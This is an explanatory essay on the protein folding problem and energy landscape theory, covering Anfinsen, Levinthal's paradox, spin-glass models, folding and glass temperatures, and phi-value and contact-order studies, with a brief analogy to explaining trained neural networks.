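# Protein folding theory, AlphaFold, and what they suggest about explaining trained neural networks

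## What is the protein folding problem?

A protein starts as a long flexible chain and folds into the compact three-dimensional shape in which it works. Proteins catalyse reactions in living cells, carry signals and give cells much of their structure, and most of these jobs depend on shape. The protein folding problem is the question of how the order of the units along the chain determines that shape. *The Protein Folding Problem* (Dill, Ozkan and colleagues, 2008) traces the question to about 1960, when the first protein structures at atomic resolution showed helices packed together in unexpectedly irregular ways. Two very different kinds of research have since changed the field. From 1987, physicists developed a statistical theory that explains in general terms how folding can be fast. Much later, researchers developed learned models, whose predictions come from parameters fitted to data.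 One of these, DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of particular proteins.

The units of the chain are amino acids. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Protein Folding and the Thermodynamic Hypothesis, 1950-1962*, there are some twenty kinds, each with a common root and its own side group, and they can join in any order into chains of several to thousands. Biochemists call an amino acid in a chain a residue, so a 100-residue protein is a chain of 100 amino acids. Some side groups are hydrophobic (they mix poorly with water, as oil does), and others are hydrophilic. As a first guess, a chain in water should ball up with its hydrophobic groups inside, but a great many different balls would fit that description, according to Soft Machines' *AI and the problems of protein folding*, a physics blog post. A well-folded protein has a single native state, the compact structure,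 or tight family of structures, in which it normally works.

### The refolding experiment

The classic evidence that the sequence fixes the native state came from the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen. His Nobel lecture, *Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains* (Anfinsen, 1973), describes work on ribonuclease, a cow enzyme of 124 residues. Four sulfur-to-sulfur bridges, called disulfide bonds, hold the folded enzyme together by joining eight sulfur-bearing residues in pairs. The first residue has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, the next three and the last only one. That gives 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 possible pairings, only one of which occurs in the natural enzyme.

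The experimenters broke all four bridges and unfolded the chain. They then let bridges form again in a strong solution of urea, which kept the chain from folding, so the native structure could not guide how the sulfurs paired. This "scrambled" ribonuclease had about 1 per cent of the natural enzyme's activity, close to what random pairing would give, since only one of the 105 possible pairings is correct. Next they removed the urea and added a little of a chemical that allows bridges to break and re-form. Without a template or a cell, the mixture gradually turned into a uniform product that they could not tell from natural ribonuclease. The process often took hours, whereas a cell builds such a chain in about two minutes. This discrepancy led the group to discover an enzyme in cells that speeds up the reshuffling. But that enzyme appears to swap bridges at random, so it supplies no information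 about which pairing is right.

Anfinsen concluded from this and similar work that, under a protein's normal conditions, the native state is the one in which the free energy of the whole system, protein and surroundings together, is lowest. He called this the thermodynamic hypothesis. Free energy combines the energy of a state with the number of ways of being in it, so a state can be stable because its energy is low or because it includes many different arrangements. Dill and colleagues describe the result as a division of labour, in which evolution changes the sequence and physical chemistry determines how it folds. The hypothesis works well for many small proteins, but they also list exceptions, including insulin and a family of proteins called serpins, whose working forms are stuck in states that are not the most stable. Other proteins have several structures or none.

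Biophysicists usually picture folding using an energy landscape, which gives the energy of a chain as a function of its shape. Low-energy shapes are the valleys of the landscape, and ridges of higher energy separate them. *AlphaFold and Protein Folding* (Bowman, 2024) describes a protein as hopping at random among an enormous set of shapes and spending exponentially more time in those of lower energy. The probability of a shape with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. kT measures the strength of thermal jostling and is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole at room temperature.

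Any single unfolded shape is therefore very improbable, but there are so many of them that their number offsets most of the native state's advantage. Dill and colleagues put the remaining advantage at only 5 to 10 kilocalories per mole, which still means thousands of folded molecules, or at the upper end millions, for each unfolded one. Because this advantage is a small difference between two large quantities, the landscape is hard to calculate.

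### How long a random search would take

Even if a protein's folded shape is the one with the lowest energy, the chain still has to reach it. The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal raised this difficulty in a short talk, which survives in a listener's notes. In *How to Fold Graciously*, Levinthal (1969) considered a protein of 150 residues with 450 degrees of freedom, meaning 450 angles that can vary separately. Specifying each angle only to about a tenth of a radian, he still counted some 10^300 possible configurations. A protein folds in a few seconds, and in that time it could pass through perhaps 10^8 of them.

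The version that most textbooks use is simpler. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, take a chain of 101 amino acids, which has 100 links, and give each link three possible states. The calculation then runs:

- number of shapes: 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47
- shapes sampled: 10^13 per second, or about 3 × 10^20 per year
- time to try them all: about 10^27 years

*The Levinthal paradox* (Karplus, 1997) estimates that a 100-residue protein would need about 10^52 years to try every possible shape, assuming 10^70 shapes and 10^−11 seconds for each. The universe is a little over 10^10 years old, and real proteins mostly fold in milliseconds to seconds. The exact inputs hardly matter because the gap is so large. Anfinsen similarly estimated that staphylococcal nuclease, a bacterial enzyme of 149 residues, has between 4^149 and 9^149 possible shapes. His group had measured its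 refolding, which went in two phases with half-times of about 50 and 200 milliseconds.

The count shows that proteins can't fold by an unguided search. Levinthal proposed that local interactions form quickly and steer the rest of the folding. He also doubted that the native state has to have the lowest free energy. It might just be a deep local minimum that the chain reaches early. His evidence was a mutant form of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase that refolded only below 37°C but, once folded, stayed intact up to 90°C. However, the slow step turned out to be the pairing of two finished subunits, so the experiment is mainly evidence about how subunits assemble and only weak evidence about how a single chain folds.

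Zwanzig and colleagues showed how little guidance would be enough. In their model each link is either correct or incorrect, there are two ways of being incorrect, and an incorrect link costs an extra energy U. The average time to reach the fully correct chain of N links is then approximately

T ≈ (1 + K)^N / (N k₀), with K = 2e^(−U/kT),

where k₀ is the rate at which a correct link goes wrong. If U is zero, K equals 2 and the formula returns Levinthal's 3^100. If U is 2kT, K falls to about 0.27, and 3^100 gives way to 1.27^100, which is about 2.5 × 10^10. With incorrect links correcting themselves at 10^9 per second, the chain folds in roughly one second. An energy bias of about twice the thermal jostling removes some 37 powers of ten from the count.

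The model assumes that each link has a correct setting that is energetically favoured regardless of the other links, and this is the part that most needs explaining. In real proteins, the favoured setting often depends on the rest of the chain. Dill and colleagues mention "chameleon" sequences, short stretches that form a helix in one protein and part of a flat sheet in another. Zwanzig and colleagues said they did not expect the model to be of direct use in a theory of folding. Karplus wrote five years later that the paradox was no longer a worry, and that the open issue was how a real sequence produces a bias over enough of its landscape. Physicists' general answer was the folding funnel, a landscape that is rough in detail but slopes on average towards the native state.

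### Three questions with one name

"The folding problem" has meant more than one thing, which causes much of the confusion about whether anyone has solved it. Dill and colleagues separate three questions. The first, structure prediction, is which native state a given sequence adopts. The second, the folding process, is about kinetics, meaning what routes a chain takes to that state and why it gets there so fast. The third, the folding code, is what balance of forces makes one structure stable for ribonuclease and a different one stable for another protein.

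Dill and colleagues think the hydrophobic effect plays a leading part in folding. This effect is the tendency of oily side groups to cluster away from water. Moving one of these groups out of water stabilizes the protein by 1 to 2 kilocalories per mole, and a protein has many of them. Researchers have also jumbled sequences while keeping only the pattern of hydrophobic and hydrophilic residues, and the chains still folded to the expected native states. But hydrogen bonds are worth perhaps 1 to 4 kilocalories per mole each, and the folded state is only 5 to 10 kilocalories per mole more stable than the unfolded one, so no type of force is small enough to ignore.

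The three questions are connected in principle. Someone who knew the forces exactly and had unlimited computing power could simulate the chain's motion, observe its route and read off the final structure. In practice, such simulation has reached only small proteins, of 10 to 80 residues according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021). Researchers have therefore worked on the questions separately, and progress on one has often not advanced the others. Protein designers, for example, have built new proteins that fold as intended, though the forces are not fully understood. Karplus granted in 1997 that a complete solution of the folding process would also yield the structures, but he thought prediction was more likely to come from analysing known structures. He was right, since AlphaFold learned from such structures. Bouatta and colleagues compare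 it to a powerful new experimental technique, in that it supplies the structure without explaining how the chain reached it. Similarly, a general explanation of why proteins fold quickly is not enough to predict the shape of any particular protein.

Soft Machines lists two further problems. Around 30 per cent of the proteins in human cells never fold, and some proteins fold wrongly and clump together, as in Alzheimer's disease. Neither problem was the main target of the statistical theory or of structure prediction.

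### Averages and arrangements

Physicists have long used averages to study systems with too many parts to follow one by one. In *Science and Complexity*, the mathematician Warren Weaver (1948), then at the Rockefeller Foundation, asked where this method stops working. He began with a billiard table. Classical mechanics can follow one ball, or with effort two or three, but ten or fifteen are too many in practice. With millions of balls, the problem becomes easier again if one asks about averages instead of individual balls. Nobody can trace a particular ball, but one can calculate how many balls strike a stretch of the rail each second, or how far a ball travels on average between collisions. Life insurance works the same way, without any theory of why a particular customer dies.

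Weaver called such cases problems of disorganized complexity. He noted that the statistical formulas work only if the balls move in a helter-skelter way. If someone lines them up and sends them off in exactly parallel paths, they never collide, and the formulas give wrong answers even with just as many balls. He placed a large middle region, organized complexity, between the simple problems and the disorganized ones. In this region, a sizeable number of factors depend on one another in a particular arrangement. His examples ranged from genes to the price of wheat. They included protein molecules, but he asked whether these can copy their own pattern and did not discuss folding. For such problems, he wrote, "something more is needed than the mathematics of averages", and he hoped the new electronic computers would help.

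The economist Friedrich Hayek adopted the distinction and asked what a theory can still do in the organized case. In *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) argued that when an outcome depends on how individual elements connect, statistics about the elements cannot replace information about each one. Without that information, a theory can make only what he called pattern predictions, which describe general features of the structure that will form but nothing specific about its parts. For example, someone who knows the rules of a ball game can predict the kinds of moves players will make but not who will win. Hayek considered such predictions second best, but he insisted that they were still scientific because events can prove them false.

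Hayek's reason for the limit fits proteins badly. He held that the hard part is collecting the particular facts, since no observer can gather what every participant in a market knows. A protein's sequence is easy to determine, and if Anfinsen was right, the sequence and the surrounding conditions are all the facts there are. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a later study of Hayek's method, describes an obstacle that fits proteins better: a theory may be underspecified, so that even complete data would not yield a full explanation. For proteins, the theory was weak because the energies were poorly known, and the search was also laborious.

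By Weaver's test, a protein seems to be a clear case of organized complexity. Shuffling the residues of ribonuclease would leave every simple average over them unchanged, but there is no reason to expect the result to be an enzyme. Levinthal doubted that a random sequence of 150 amino acids would have a unique fold at all. Anfinsen's group found that a fragment made of the first 126 of nuclease's 149 residues, which include the whole active centre, has about 0.12 per cent of the enzyme's activity. A statistical theory may still explain something about proteins, partly because not every detail matters for every question. The same group attached fairly long artificial chains to eight of the eleven amino groups of ribonuclease, and the enzyme still worked and could refold. In Hayek's terms, the native state of a given sequence is a particular, but the speed of folding, or a chain's ability to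 fold at all, might be a pattern that many different sequences share.

People who study trained neural networks face a similar puzzle. A network is also a specific arrangement of many parts, often billions of numerical parameters set by training, and researchers can read every parameter without knowing why the network behaves as it does. Some look for a statistical theory, and others train further models to explain the network. Protein folding researchers have already spent a long time trying both kinds of approach.

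## How does energy landscape theory describe folding statistically?

Energy landscape theory treats the energies of a protein's many misfolded shapes as random numbers and assigns systematically lower energies only to shapes that resemble the native state. A few averages then determine when a chain can fold and when it gets stuck. *Spin glasses and the statistical mechanics of protein folding* (Bryngelson and Wolynes, 1987) introduced the first version, using mathematics that physicists had developed for disordered magnets.

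Zwanzig and colleagues showed that a modest energy bias removes most of Levinthal's search, but their model chain is far more stable than a real protein. With a penalty of 2kT for each incorrect link, a chain of 100 links would be about 130kT more stable folded than unfolded. Plotkin and Onuchic (2002), in *Understanding protein folding with energy landscape theory*, repeat the calculation for barnase, a bacterial enzyme of about 110 residues with a measured stability of about 20kT, or 0.18kT per residue. If the residues acted independently, each would be in its native state only 55 per cent of the time, and the chain would need about a billion years to reach the native state in all of them at once. The residues of a real protein must therefore stabilize one another, and a theory of folding has to deal with energies that depend on the whole shape.

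### The energies of a random chain

When a chain with its amino acids in random order collapses into a ball, residues from distant parts of the chain come into contact. Some of these contacts lower the energy and others raise it. The chain can't form only the contacts that lower the energy, because pulling two oily residues together also pulls their neighbours together, and on a random chain many of those neighbours will be badly matched. Physicists call this frustration, the impossibility of satisfying all of a system's interactions at once.

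*Frustration in Biomolecules* (Ferreiro, Komives and Wolynes, 2013) explains frustration with three magnetic atoms at the corners of a triangle. Each atom's spin points up or down, and each pair has its lowest energy when the two spins are opposite. Two of the spins can be opposite, but the third must match one of them, so at least one pair always has a high energy. A spin glass is a magnet with conflicts of this kind scattered through it at random. Its spins have many arrangements with nearly the same low energy and very little in common, and it moves between them extremely slowly.

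In 1987, nobody could calculate the energy of every shape of a real protein, so Bryngelson and Wolynes replaced the true energy function with a random one that has the same statistics, much as Eugene Wigner had used random matrices to describe heavy atomic nuclei. The energy of a compact shape is the sum of the energies of its many contacts, and a sum of many roughly independent terms follows a bell curve. The energies of the misfolded shapes therefore have a Gaussian distribution with a mean Ē and a standard deviation ΔE, which is the ruggedness of the landscape.

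They then assumed that each shape's energy is an independent draw from this distribution. This is the random energy model, which the physicist Bernard Derrida had devised for spin glasses around 1980. Independence is a drastic simplification, but Bryngelson and Wolynes defended it by arguing that changing the state of one residue brings very different parts of the chain into contact, so neighbouring shapes can have unrelated energies. Later, more detailed calculations also support the assumption. According to *Theory of Protein Folding* (Onuchic, Luthey-Schulten and Wolynes, 1997), these started from a connected chain with random contact energies and produced a landscape of the same general kind, at least for chains that are fairly stiff or have many types of residue.

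### Where the low-energy states run out

Suppose a chain has Ω₀ compact shapes. Its configurational entropy is S₀ = kB ln Ω₀, where kB is the k of the earlier formulas. The expected number of shapes with an energy near E is Ω₀ multiplied by the height of the bell curve there. Taking the logarithm gives the entropy at each energy:

S(E) = S₀ − kB (E − Ē)² / (2ΔE²)

This is an upside-down parabola. There are a great many shapes of average energy, fewer at lower energies, and at some point the expected number drops below one. The bell curve itself goes on for ever, but a finite number of draws has a lowest member, and it very probably lies close to the energy at which S(E) reaches zero:

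E₀ = Ē − ΔE √(2S₀/kB)

For a random chain, the theory gives a good estimate of the lowest energy but doesn't identify the shape that has it. In the same way, one can estimate the height of the tallest of a million people from the average and spread of their heights without knowing who that person is.

The next step is to bring in temperature. A chain at temperature T favours low energies by the factor e^(−E/kBT), but there are far more shapes at higher ones. The two effects balance at

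E(T) = Ē − ΔE² / (kBT)

Putting this energy into the formula for S(E) gives the entropy that the chain still has at that temperature:

S(T) = S₀ − ΔE² / (2kBT²)

As the chain cools, it occupies fewer and fewer shapes, and S(T) falls to zero at the glass temperature:

TG = √(ΔE² / (2kB S₀))

The freezing temperature, TG, is higher for a more rugged landscape and lower for a chain with more possible shapes. Below TG, the chain is stuck in one of a few deep traps. Bryngelson and Wolynes pointed out that in a solution of identical chains, every molecule would then have a definite shape, but different molecules would have different ones. TG is called the glass transition temperature by analogy with liquids that cool into a disordered solid without crystallizing.

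The slowdown begins well before the chain freezes. Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues, in *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, estimate how long a chain takes to leave a typical trap. Most shapes around the trap have roughly the average energy Ē, so the chain has to climb by about ΔE²/(kBT). The escape time is then roughly

τ = τ₀ exp[(ΔE/kBT)²]

where τ₀ is the time that a large segment of chain needs to move. Because the temperature enters as a square, cooling slows the chain faster than it slows an ordinary chemical reaction. Close to TG the formula needs correcting, and at TG itself the escape takes about as long as a search through all Ω₀ compact shapes. Levinthal's random search has returned, though over a smaller set of shapes.

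A chain with a random sequence is a poor candidate for a working protein even if it occupies its lowest-energy state. Its few lowest-energy shapes have nearly equal energies and share almost no contacts, so a small change in the sequence or the surroundings can make a very different shape the most stable one.

### One systematic bias

Bryngelson and Wolynes thought that real proteins differ from random chains only in how well their interactions agree. In the protein structures then known, helices and sheets fit the overall packing of the chain, and the various interactions seldom conflict. Otherwise, they argued, methods that predict helices and sheets from the sequence would have failed spectacularly. They called this idea the principle of minimal frustration. They also credited the Japanese biophysicist Nobuhiro Gō, who had already used such agreement extensively in models of folding. Gō's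 principle of structural consistency requires a protein's local structures to be compatible with its overall fold.

To express the principle mathematically, the theory gives every contact that occurs in the native state an energy below the average of the other contacts, whose energies stay random. The misfolded part of the landscape is therefore still that of a random chain, but the landscape also slopes down toward the native state, because shapes with more native contacts have lower energies on average.

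Bryngelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy chain of 27 beads of two kinds on a cubic grid. The most compact shapes are 3 × 3 × 3 cubes with 28 contacts. A contact between like beads has an energy of −3, and a contact between unlike beads −1. In one sequence, all 28 contacts of the lowest-energy shape join like beads, for a total of −84. A shape at −78 still has 26 of those contacts. In another sequence, the lowest-energy shape has four unavoidable unlike contacts and a total of −76, and another shape at −72 shares only 9 contacts with it. The first sequence's low-energy shapes resemble one another, but a chain with the second sequence would have to unfold almost completely to get from the −72 shape to the −76 one.

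To use the slope in a calculation, the theory needs a measure of how native a shape is. The usual one is Q, the fraction of native contacts that a partly folded chain has formed, which runs from 0 to 1. (The 1987 paper counted native residues instead.) All the shapes with the same Q form a group, and each group gets its own random energy model, with mean Ē(Q), ruggedness ΔE(Q) and entropy S₀(Q). The energy and entropy at temperature T follow exactly as before, and subtracting T times the entropy from the energy gives the free energy:

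F(Q,T) = Ē(Q) − ΔE²(Q) / (2kBT) − T S₀(Q)

The first term is the slope of the funnel, and it falls as Q rises. The second term lowers the free energy because a chain on a rugged landscape spends most of its time in shapes that are lower in energy than average for their Q. The third, the entropy term, opposes folding because few shapes have many native contacts. At high temperatures the entropy term dominates and F is lowest at small Q, where the chain is unfolded. At low temperatures F is lowest near Q = 1. At temperatures in between, F usually has two minima separated by a barrier, and the chain switches between folded and unfolded in an all-or-none way.

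The barrier depends on how the entropy S₀(Q) falls as Q rises. Plotkin, Wang and Wolynes, in *Statistical mechanics of a correlated energy landscape model for protein folding funnels*, found that if S₀(Q) fell in a straight line, the two minima would merge into one near Q = ½. In a real chain, the first contacts tie together distant stretches and remove a lot of freedom, while later ones remove less. The chain therefore loses entropy early, but much of the compensating drop in energy comes late. In their calculation for a 27-bead chain with only pairwise contacts, the barrier was about 1kBT high. It grew when they added forces that require three or more residues to come together, as packing oily side groups probably does.

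The American biophysicist Ken Dill, lead author of the 2008 review, reached the idea of the funnel by a separate route, starting from polymer physics and the hydrophobic effect. He introduced the term "funnel" in a 1987 article on the stability of globular proteins. His work emphasized how collapse reduces the number of shapes available to a chain. In most drawings of a funnel, the height represents energy and the width represents the number of shapes. The real landscape has as many dimensions as the chain has ways of moving, so any drawing leaves most of it out.

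### Folding before freezing

The folding temperature TF is the temperature at which the folded and unfolded states are equally likely. To find it, one sets their free energies equal. The native state has essentially one backbone shape and so almost no configurational entropy, which makes its free energy simply its energy, EN. The unfolded side has the free energy given above, with Q close to zero. Writing δE for Ē − EN, the stability gap between the native state and the average misfolded compact state, the condition is

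δE = TF S₀ + ΔE² / (2kBTF)

The gap must be large enough to offset both the entropy the chain loses and the energy it could have gained by settling into low-energy misfolded shapes. Bryngelson and colleagues used "stability gap" for the much smaller energy difference between the native state and the lowest-energy misfolded shape, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

Plotkin and Onuchic compare this gap with the depth of the lowest state that a random chain of the same composition would have. Dividing δE by Ē − E₀ leaves an expression in which only the two temperatures appear:

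δE / (Ē − E₀) = ½ (TF/TG + TG/TF)

If TF equals TG, the right-hand side is 1, and the native state is no deeper than the best state of a random chain. For TF to exceed TG, the native state must lie below anything that a random chain is likely to reach. (The expression also has solutions with TF below TG, but the free-energy formula behind it is not valid there.)

The ratio TF/TG matters for folding speed because the native state is stable only below TF, while the chain can move freely only above TG. If TF is higher than TG, both conditions hold at temperatures between the two. If TF is lower, a cooling chain freezes in a trap before the native state becomes the most stable one. Onuchic and colleagues therefore give TF/TG greater than 1 as the condition for fast folding. They add that in this approximation the ratio does not depend on chain length, since S₀, ΔE² and the stability gap all grow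 in proportion to length.

Lowering the native energy raises TF/TG, and so does raising the energies of the competing compact shapes. The best two-letter toy chain had a ratio of about 1.3. When the modellers added a third kind of bead, the lowest energy stayed the same, but the energies of the competing shapes went up. TF rose, TG fell, and the ratio reached 1.6.

### A protein of 60 residues

Onuchic and colleagues apply the theory to a small helical protein of 60 residues. They assume that the chain collapses quickly and that the collapsed chain is already about 60 per cent helical, though not necessarily in the right places. Both effects reduce the number of possible shapes, leaving an entropy S₀ of about 40kB. This corresponds to e^40, or roughly 2 × 10^17, shapes, compared with about 4 × 10^28 if each residue had three states. They set TF/TG to 1.6 by matching the protein to the three-letter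 toy chain.

These two numbers fix everything else, if ΔE serves as the unit of energy:

- lowest state of a random chain: √80, or 8.94 below the mean
- glass temperature: kBTG = 1/8.94 = 0.112
- folding temperature: kBTF = 1.6 × 0.112 = 0.179
- entropy term in the folding condition: 0.179 × 40 = 7.16
- ruggedness term: 1/(2 × 0.179) = 2.80
- native state: 7.16 + 2.80, or 9.95 below the mean after rounding

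The native state is therefore only about one unit of ruggedness, or 11 per cent, deeper than the lowest-energy state expected for a random chain. The unfolded side of the balance gives the same depth for the native state. At TF a typical misfolded shape lies 5.59 below the mean, and the chain still has an entropy of about 24.4kB, so it is spread over some 4 × 10^10 shapes. Multiplying that entropy by the temperature gives 4.36, and adding 5.59 gives 9.95.

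The 1997 review also gives a shorter formula for the ratio, TF/TG ≈ (δE/ΔE) √(2kB/S₀), which keeps only the entropy term of the folding condition. For a ratio of 1.6, this formula gives a gap of 7.16, which would make the native state higher in energy than the lowest state of a random chain. This happens because the formula omits the ruggedness term, so 7.16 is not comparable to 8.94.

This small advantage has a large effect because ½(x + 1/x) is almost flat near x = 1, so the ratio of temperatures rises steeply at first as the native state deepens. A native state 3.5 per cent deeper than the random minimum gives a TF/TG of 1.3, and one 25 per cent deeper gives 2. In the 60-residue case, the extra depth is about 5.6kBTF, or a little under 4 kilocalories per mole if TF is around 340 K. By comparison, a random chain with the same S₀ at its glass temperature would have to search through 2 ×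 10^17 shapes, which would take about seven years at a nanosecond each.

The figure of 1.6 is less certain than the arithmetic. Plotkin and Onuchic estimated the ratio from α-lactalbumin, a milk protein of 123 residues. When this protein is compact but not folded, it takes between a millisecond and ten seconds to rearrange, whereas pieces of a free chain rearrange in about a nanosecond. Under the random energy model, this slowness implies a ratio of 1.4 to 1.9 and a TG of 180 to 240 K. A typical random chain would then have no stable shape at body temperature. But similar shapes surely have somewhat similar energies, which lowers the barriers between them. The landscape must then be more rugged to produce the same slowness, so the estimated ratio falls to about 1.1 with an entropy of 50kB, or 1.4 with 100kB. Plotkin and Onuchic think the true glass temperature probably lies between the two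 sets of estimates. All of these ratios are above 1, though the lowest is only slightly above it.

### Many routes early, few routes late

All of these formulas use averages, which are useful for a particular protein only if that protein is close to the average. A quantity is self-averaging if it is nearly the same for all typical members of an ensemble. Bryngelson and colleagues give the example of brass, where pieces of the same composition have nearly the same density and hardness even though no two have their copper and zinc atoms in the same places. They also imagine all protein chains with the length and amino acid composition of lysozyme, an enzyme in egg white that cuts certain sugar chains. Nearly all of these proteins could probably collapse into a ball of about the right size, but they would almost certainly not share the ability to fold into something that cuts those sugar chains.

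In simulations of six toy sequences with similar compositions, the freezing temperature TG ranged only from 0.96 to 1.09 (in the model's units), while the folding temperature TF ranged from 0.83 to 1.29. Three of the four randomly generated sequences had a TF below their TG. A chain's composition is therefore a good guide to the temperature at which it freezes but a poor guide to whether it folds first, because that depends on the order of its beads. In Weaver's terms, TG depends on averages and TF on arrangements, and both occur in the same formula.

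A similar division runs through the course of a single folding event. Each value of Q has its own glass temperature,

TG(Q) = √(ΔE²(Q) / (2kB S₀(Q)))

and as Q rises, the entropy S₀(Q) shrinks. For a protein folding at a fixed temperature, the available shapes may therefore run out before it reaches the native state. Up to that point the chain has a huge number of shapes and routes open to it. Different molecules of the same protein go different ways, and the rate depends on averages over all of them. A mutation that blocks one route makes little difference. Beyond that point only a few shapes remain, some of them dead ends from which the chain has to partly unfold. How long it takes to get out depends on the exact energies of those few shapes, so a single mutation can remove an intermediate or create a new one.

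In the 60-residue example at TF, the top of the free-energy barrier is at Q = 0.60 and the glass transition is at Q = 0.71. The chain therefore crosses the barrier while it still has many routes, and distinct pathways appear only when it is more than two-thirds native. Bryngelson and colleagues call this type IIA folding. In type IIB, the chain freezes before it reaches the top of the barrier. Onuchic and colleagues label their example IIB, but by these definitions it is IIA. Proteins that never freeze on the way are type I if they have a barrier and type 0A if their free energy falls all the way to the native state.

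This reinterprets the folding pathway that Levinthal proposed and many biochemists looked for. Onuchic and colleagues argue that the intermediates found in slow-folding proteins are mostly late traps, reached after most of the organizing has happened. Wolynes (1995) held that a few parameters should be enough to describe the early part of folding. The late part can't be described so briefly, because it differs for each protein. Experiments on fast-folding proteins were needed to test this picture, and they were only beginning when these papers appeared.

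### What the theory takes as given

Several of the inputs are approximations that theorists have since refined. The crudest is the assumption that different shapes have independent energies. Onuchic and colleagues report that, for a given ruggedness, correlations between the energies of similar shapes change the glass temperature very little but matter a good deal for the heights of barriers, as the estimates for α-lactalbumin show. The simple formulas also hold the energies fixed, although they change with temperature because they are averages over the surrounding water. Ferreiro and colleagues note that the criteria for measuring frustration are strictly correct only for infinitely large proteins. A chain of 60 residues becomes very slow over a range of temperatures rather than at a sharp glass transition.

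The theory also assumes minimal frustration without deriving it. Bryngelson and colleagues attribute it to natural selection, which would favour sequences that fold quickly and reliably. They expect selection to have removed only as much frustration as such folding required, so real proteins should retain some. In *Implications of thermodynamics of protein folding for evolution of primary sequences*, Shakhnovich and Gutin (1990) separately used the statistics of spin glasses to ask whether a single dominant fold is a rare product of evolution or a common property of random chains.

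The largest assumption is that a native state exists and that the theorist already knows what it is. Bryngelson and Wolynes label the native state of every residue as state zero before the calculation begins, and Plotkin and colleagues specify in advance that one shape has an unusually low energy. Q can't be defined without a list of native contacts, and many computer simulations of funnels depend on the same list. *The Dominant Folding Route Minimizes Backbone Distortion in SH3* explains that structure-based models take a known native structure and define the favourable interactions from it. Such a model can show how a chain reaches its native state, but it needs that structure as an input, which in practice came from X-ray crystallography or another experiment. Plotkin and Onuchic accordingly left predicting a structure from a particular sequence out of their review and concentrated on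 what all folding proteins have in common.

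## What did the theory explain about how proteins fold?

The most exact test of energy landscape theory used a toy chain, because nobody could measure how a real protein's free energy changes with Q, the fraction of native contacts formed. Socci, Onuchic and Wolynes (1996), in *Diffusive Dynamics of the Reaction Coordinate for Protein Folding Funnels*, simulated the 27-bead toy chain with three kinds of bead. In the model's units, its folding temperature is 1.51 and its glass temperature is about 1. Each run started from a different random shape, and the chain made small random moves, such as flipping a corner, until it reached its native cube. The average folding time was shortest at intermediate temperatures. It rose at lower temperatures because the chain got stuck in traps, and at higher temperatures because the drive to fold was weak.

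The theory treats all this motion as the random wandering of a single number, Q. When a free-energy barrier separates the unfolded chain from the folded one, the folding time is approximately

τf ≈ 2π τcorr e^(ΔF/kBT)

Here ΔF is the height of the barrier, and τcorr is the time it takes for the Q of the compact but unfolded chain to lose its correlation with its current value. At the temperature where folding was fastest, this formula agreed with the simulated time to well within a factor of two. It also followed the slowdown at higher and lower temperatures. The chain spent most of its time in compact shapes with about 7 of the 28 native contacts. Once it had crossed the barrier, it folded in about 3 per cent of the mean folding time.

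This is good evidence that Q alone captures enough of the chain's motion to give its folding time. But the barrier height, τcorr and the native structure were all inputs, and the first two came from simulations of the same chain. Socci and colleagues also tried the random energy model's formula for how fast Q wanders. The formula fitted the simulations only if ΔE² was about 15, but direct measurement gave 22 just above the glass temperature and 51 at the folding temperature. They concluded that only part of the chain has to rearrange to escape a trap, because similar shapes have similar energies. An ordinary chemical rate law fitted the same data equally well, so the test did not confirm the special temperature dependence the theory predicts.

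The theory's condition for fast folding did better in simulations. Onuchic and colleagues report that toy sequences with TF below TG took more than 10,000 times as long to fold as good ones, and 10,000 was the largest factor the simulations could measure.

### The half-folded bottleneck

For real proteins, the theory predicted roughly where the top of the barrier lies. Biochemists call the shapes there the transition state. Onuchic and colleagues placed it at Q = 0.60 for a 60-residue helical protein, and a later experiment on λ-repressor, a mostly helical protein of about 70 residues, placed it near 0.5. This was a genuine but loose prediction, based on matching a typical small protein to the 27-bead chain rather than on the structure of λ-repressor. In horse cytochrome c, which has 104 residues, the transition state comes earlier in folding, higher in the funnel. Onuchic and colleagues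 explained this after the fact by arguing that a longer chain loses entropy faster in the early stages.

The transition state exists too briefly for anyone to determine its structure directly. The British chemist Alan Fersht and his colleagues got around this by changing one residue at a time and measuring both the stability of the mutant and its folding speed. For each mutation they calculated

φ = (change in barrier height) / (change in stability)

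Suppose a mutation removes a contact that stabilizes the folded protein by 1 kilocalorie per mole. If that contact has already formed at the transition state, the barrier rises by the full kilocalorie, φ is 1, and folding at room temperature slows about fivefold. If the contact forms only later, φ is 0 and the folding speed does not change. With a φ of 0.3, folding slows by a factor of about 1.65.

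Their most studied case was chymotrypsin inhibitor 2, a 64-residue protein that contains both helix and sheet. Onuchic and colleagues interpreted the measurements as evidence for a spread-out transition state, in which residues take part to very different degrees and the partly formed region covers up to about half of the protein. The residues that matter most are also evolutionarily conserved.

Theorists had not agreed on what to expect. In 1990 Bryngelson and Wolynes estimated that the nucleus, the part of the chain that must form first, was about as large as the whole protein. Alexei Finkelstein later reduced this to about a third, and simulations by Eugene Shakhnovich's group suggested only three or four key residues. The measurements therefore helped to choose between versions of the theory. Lattice simulations of the 27-bead chain gave a similar spread in how much each residue took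 part, but larger or less well-designed chains could give two distinct groups of residues. A more specific calculation used the inhibitor's native structure and estimates of contact energies. It located the central core correctly and matched the data well for buried residues, but poorly for those exposed to water.

Moderate φ values are also common in other proteins, typically about 0.3 ± 0.2. They could arise because different molecules take different routes, since a contact that 30 per cent of molecules have formed would give a φ of 0.3. Englander and Mayne (2014) point out in *The nature of protein folding pathways* that a single loose structure would give the same result if it could adjust to a mutation more easily than the tightly packed native state.

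### Folding speed and the shape of the native state

Small proteins that fold in an all-or-none way differ enormously in speed. In the set that *A topological study of protein folding kinetics* (2018) examines, the fastest folds a million times faster than the slowest. Kevin Plaxco, Kim Simons and David Baker found in 1998 that a simple property of the native structure accounts for much of this variation. They called it relative contact order:

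CO = (1 / LN) Σ |i − j|

The sum runs over all N pairs of residues i and j that touch in the native state, and L is the length of the chain. A contact between residues 10 and 14 adds 4 to the sum, and one between residues 10 and 60 adds 50. Proteins made of helices have mostly local contacts, while many sheets join distant parts of the chain. *A simple measure of native-state topology and chain connectivity* confirms the correlation for 26 proteins and finds that helical ones tend to fold faster.

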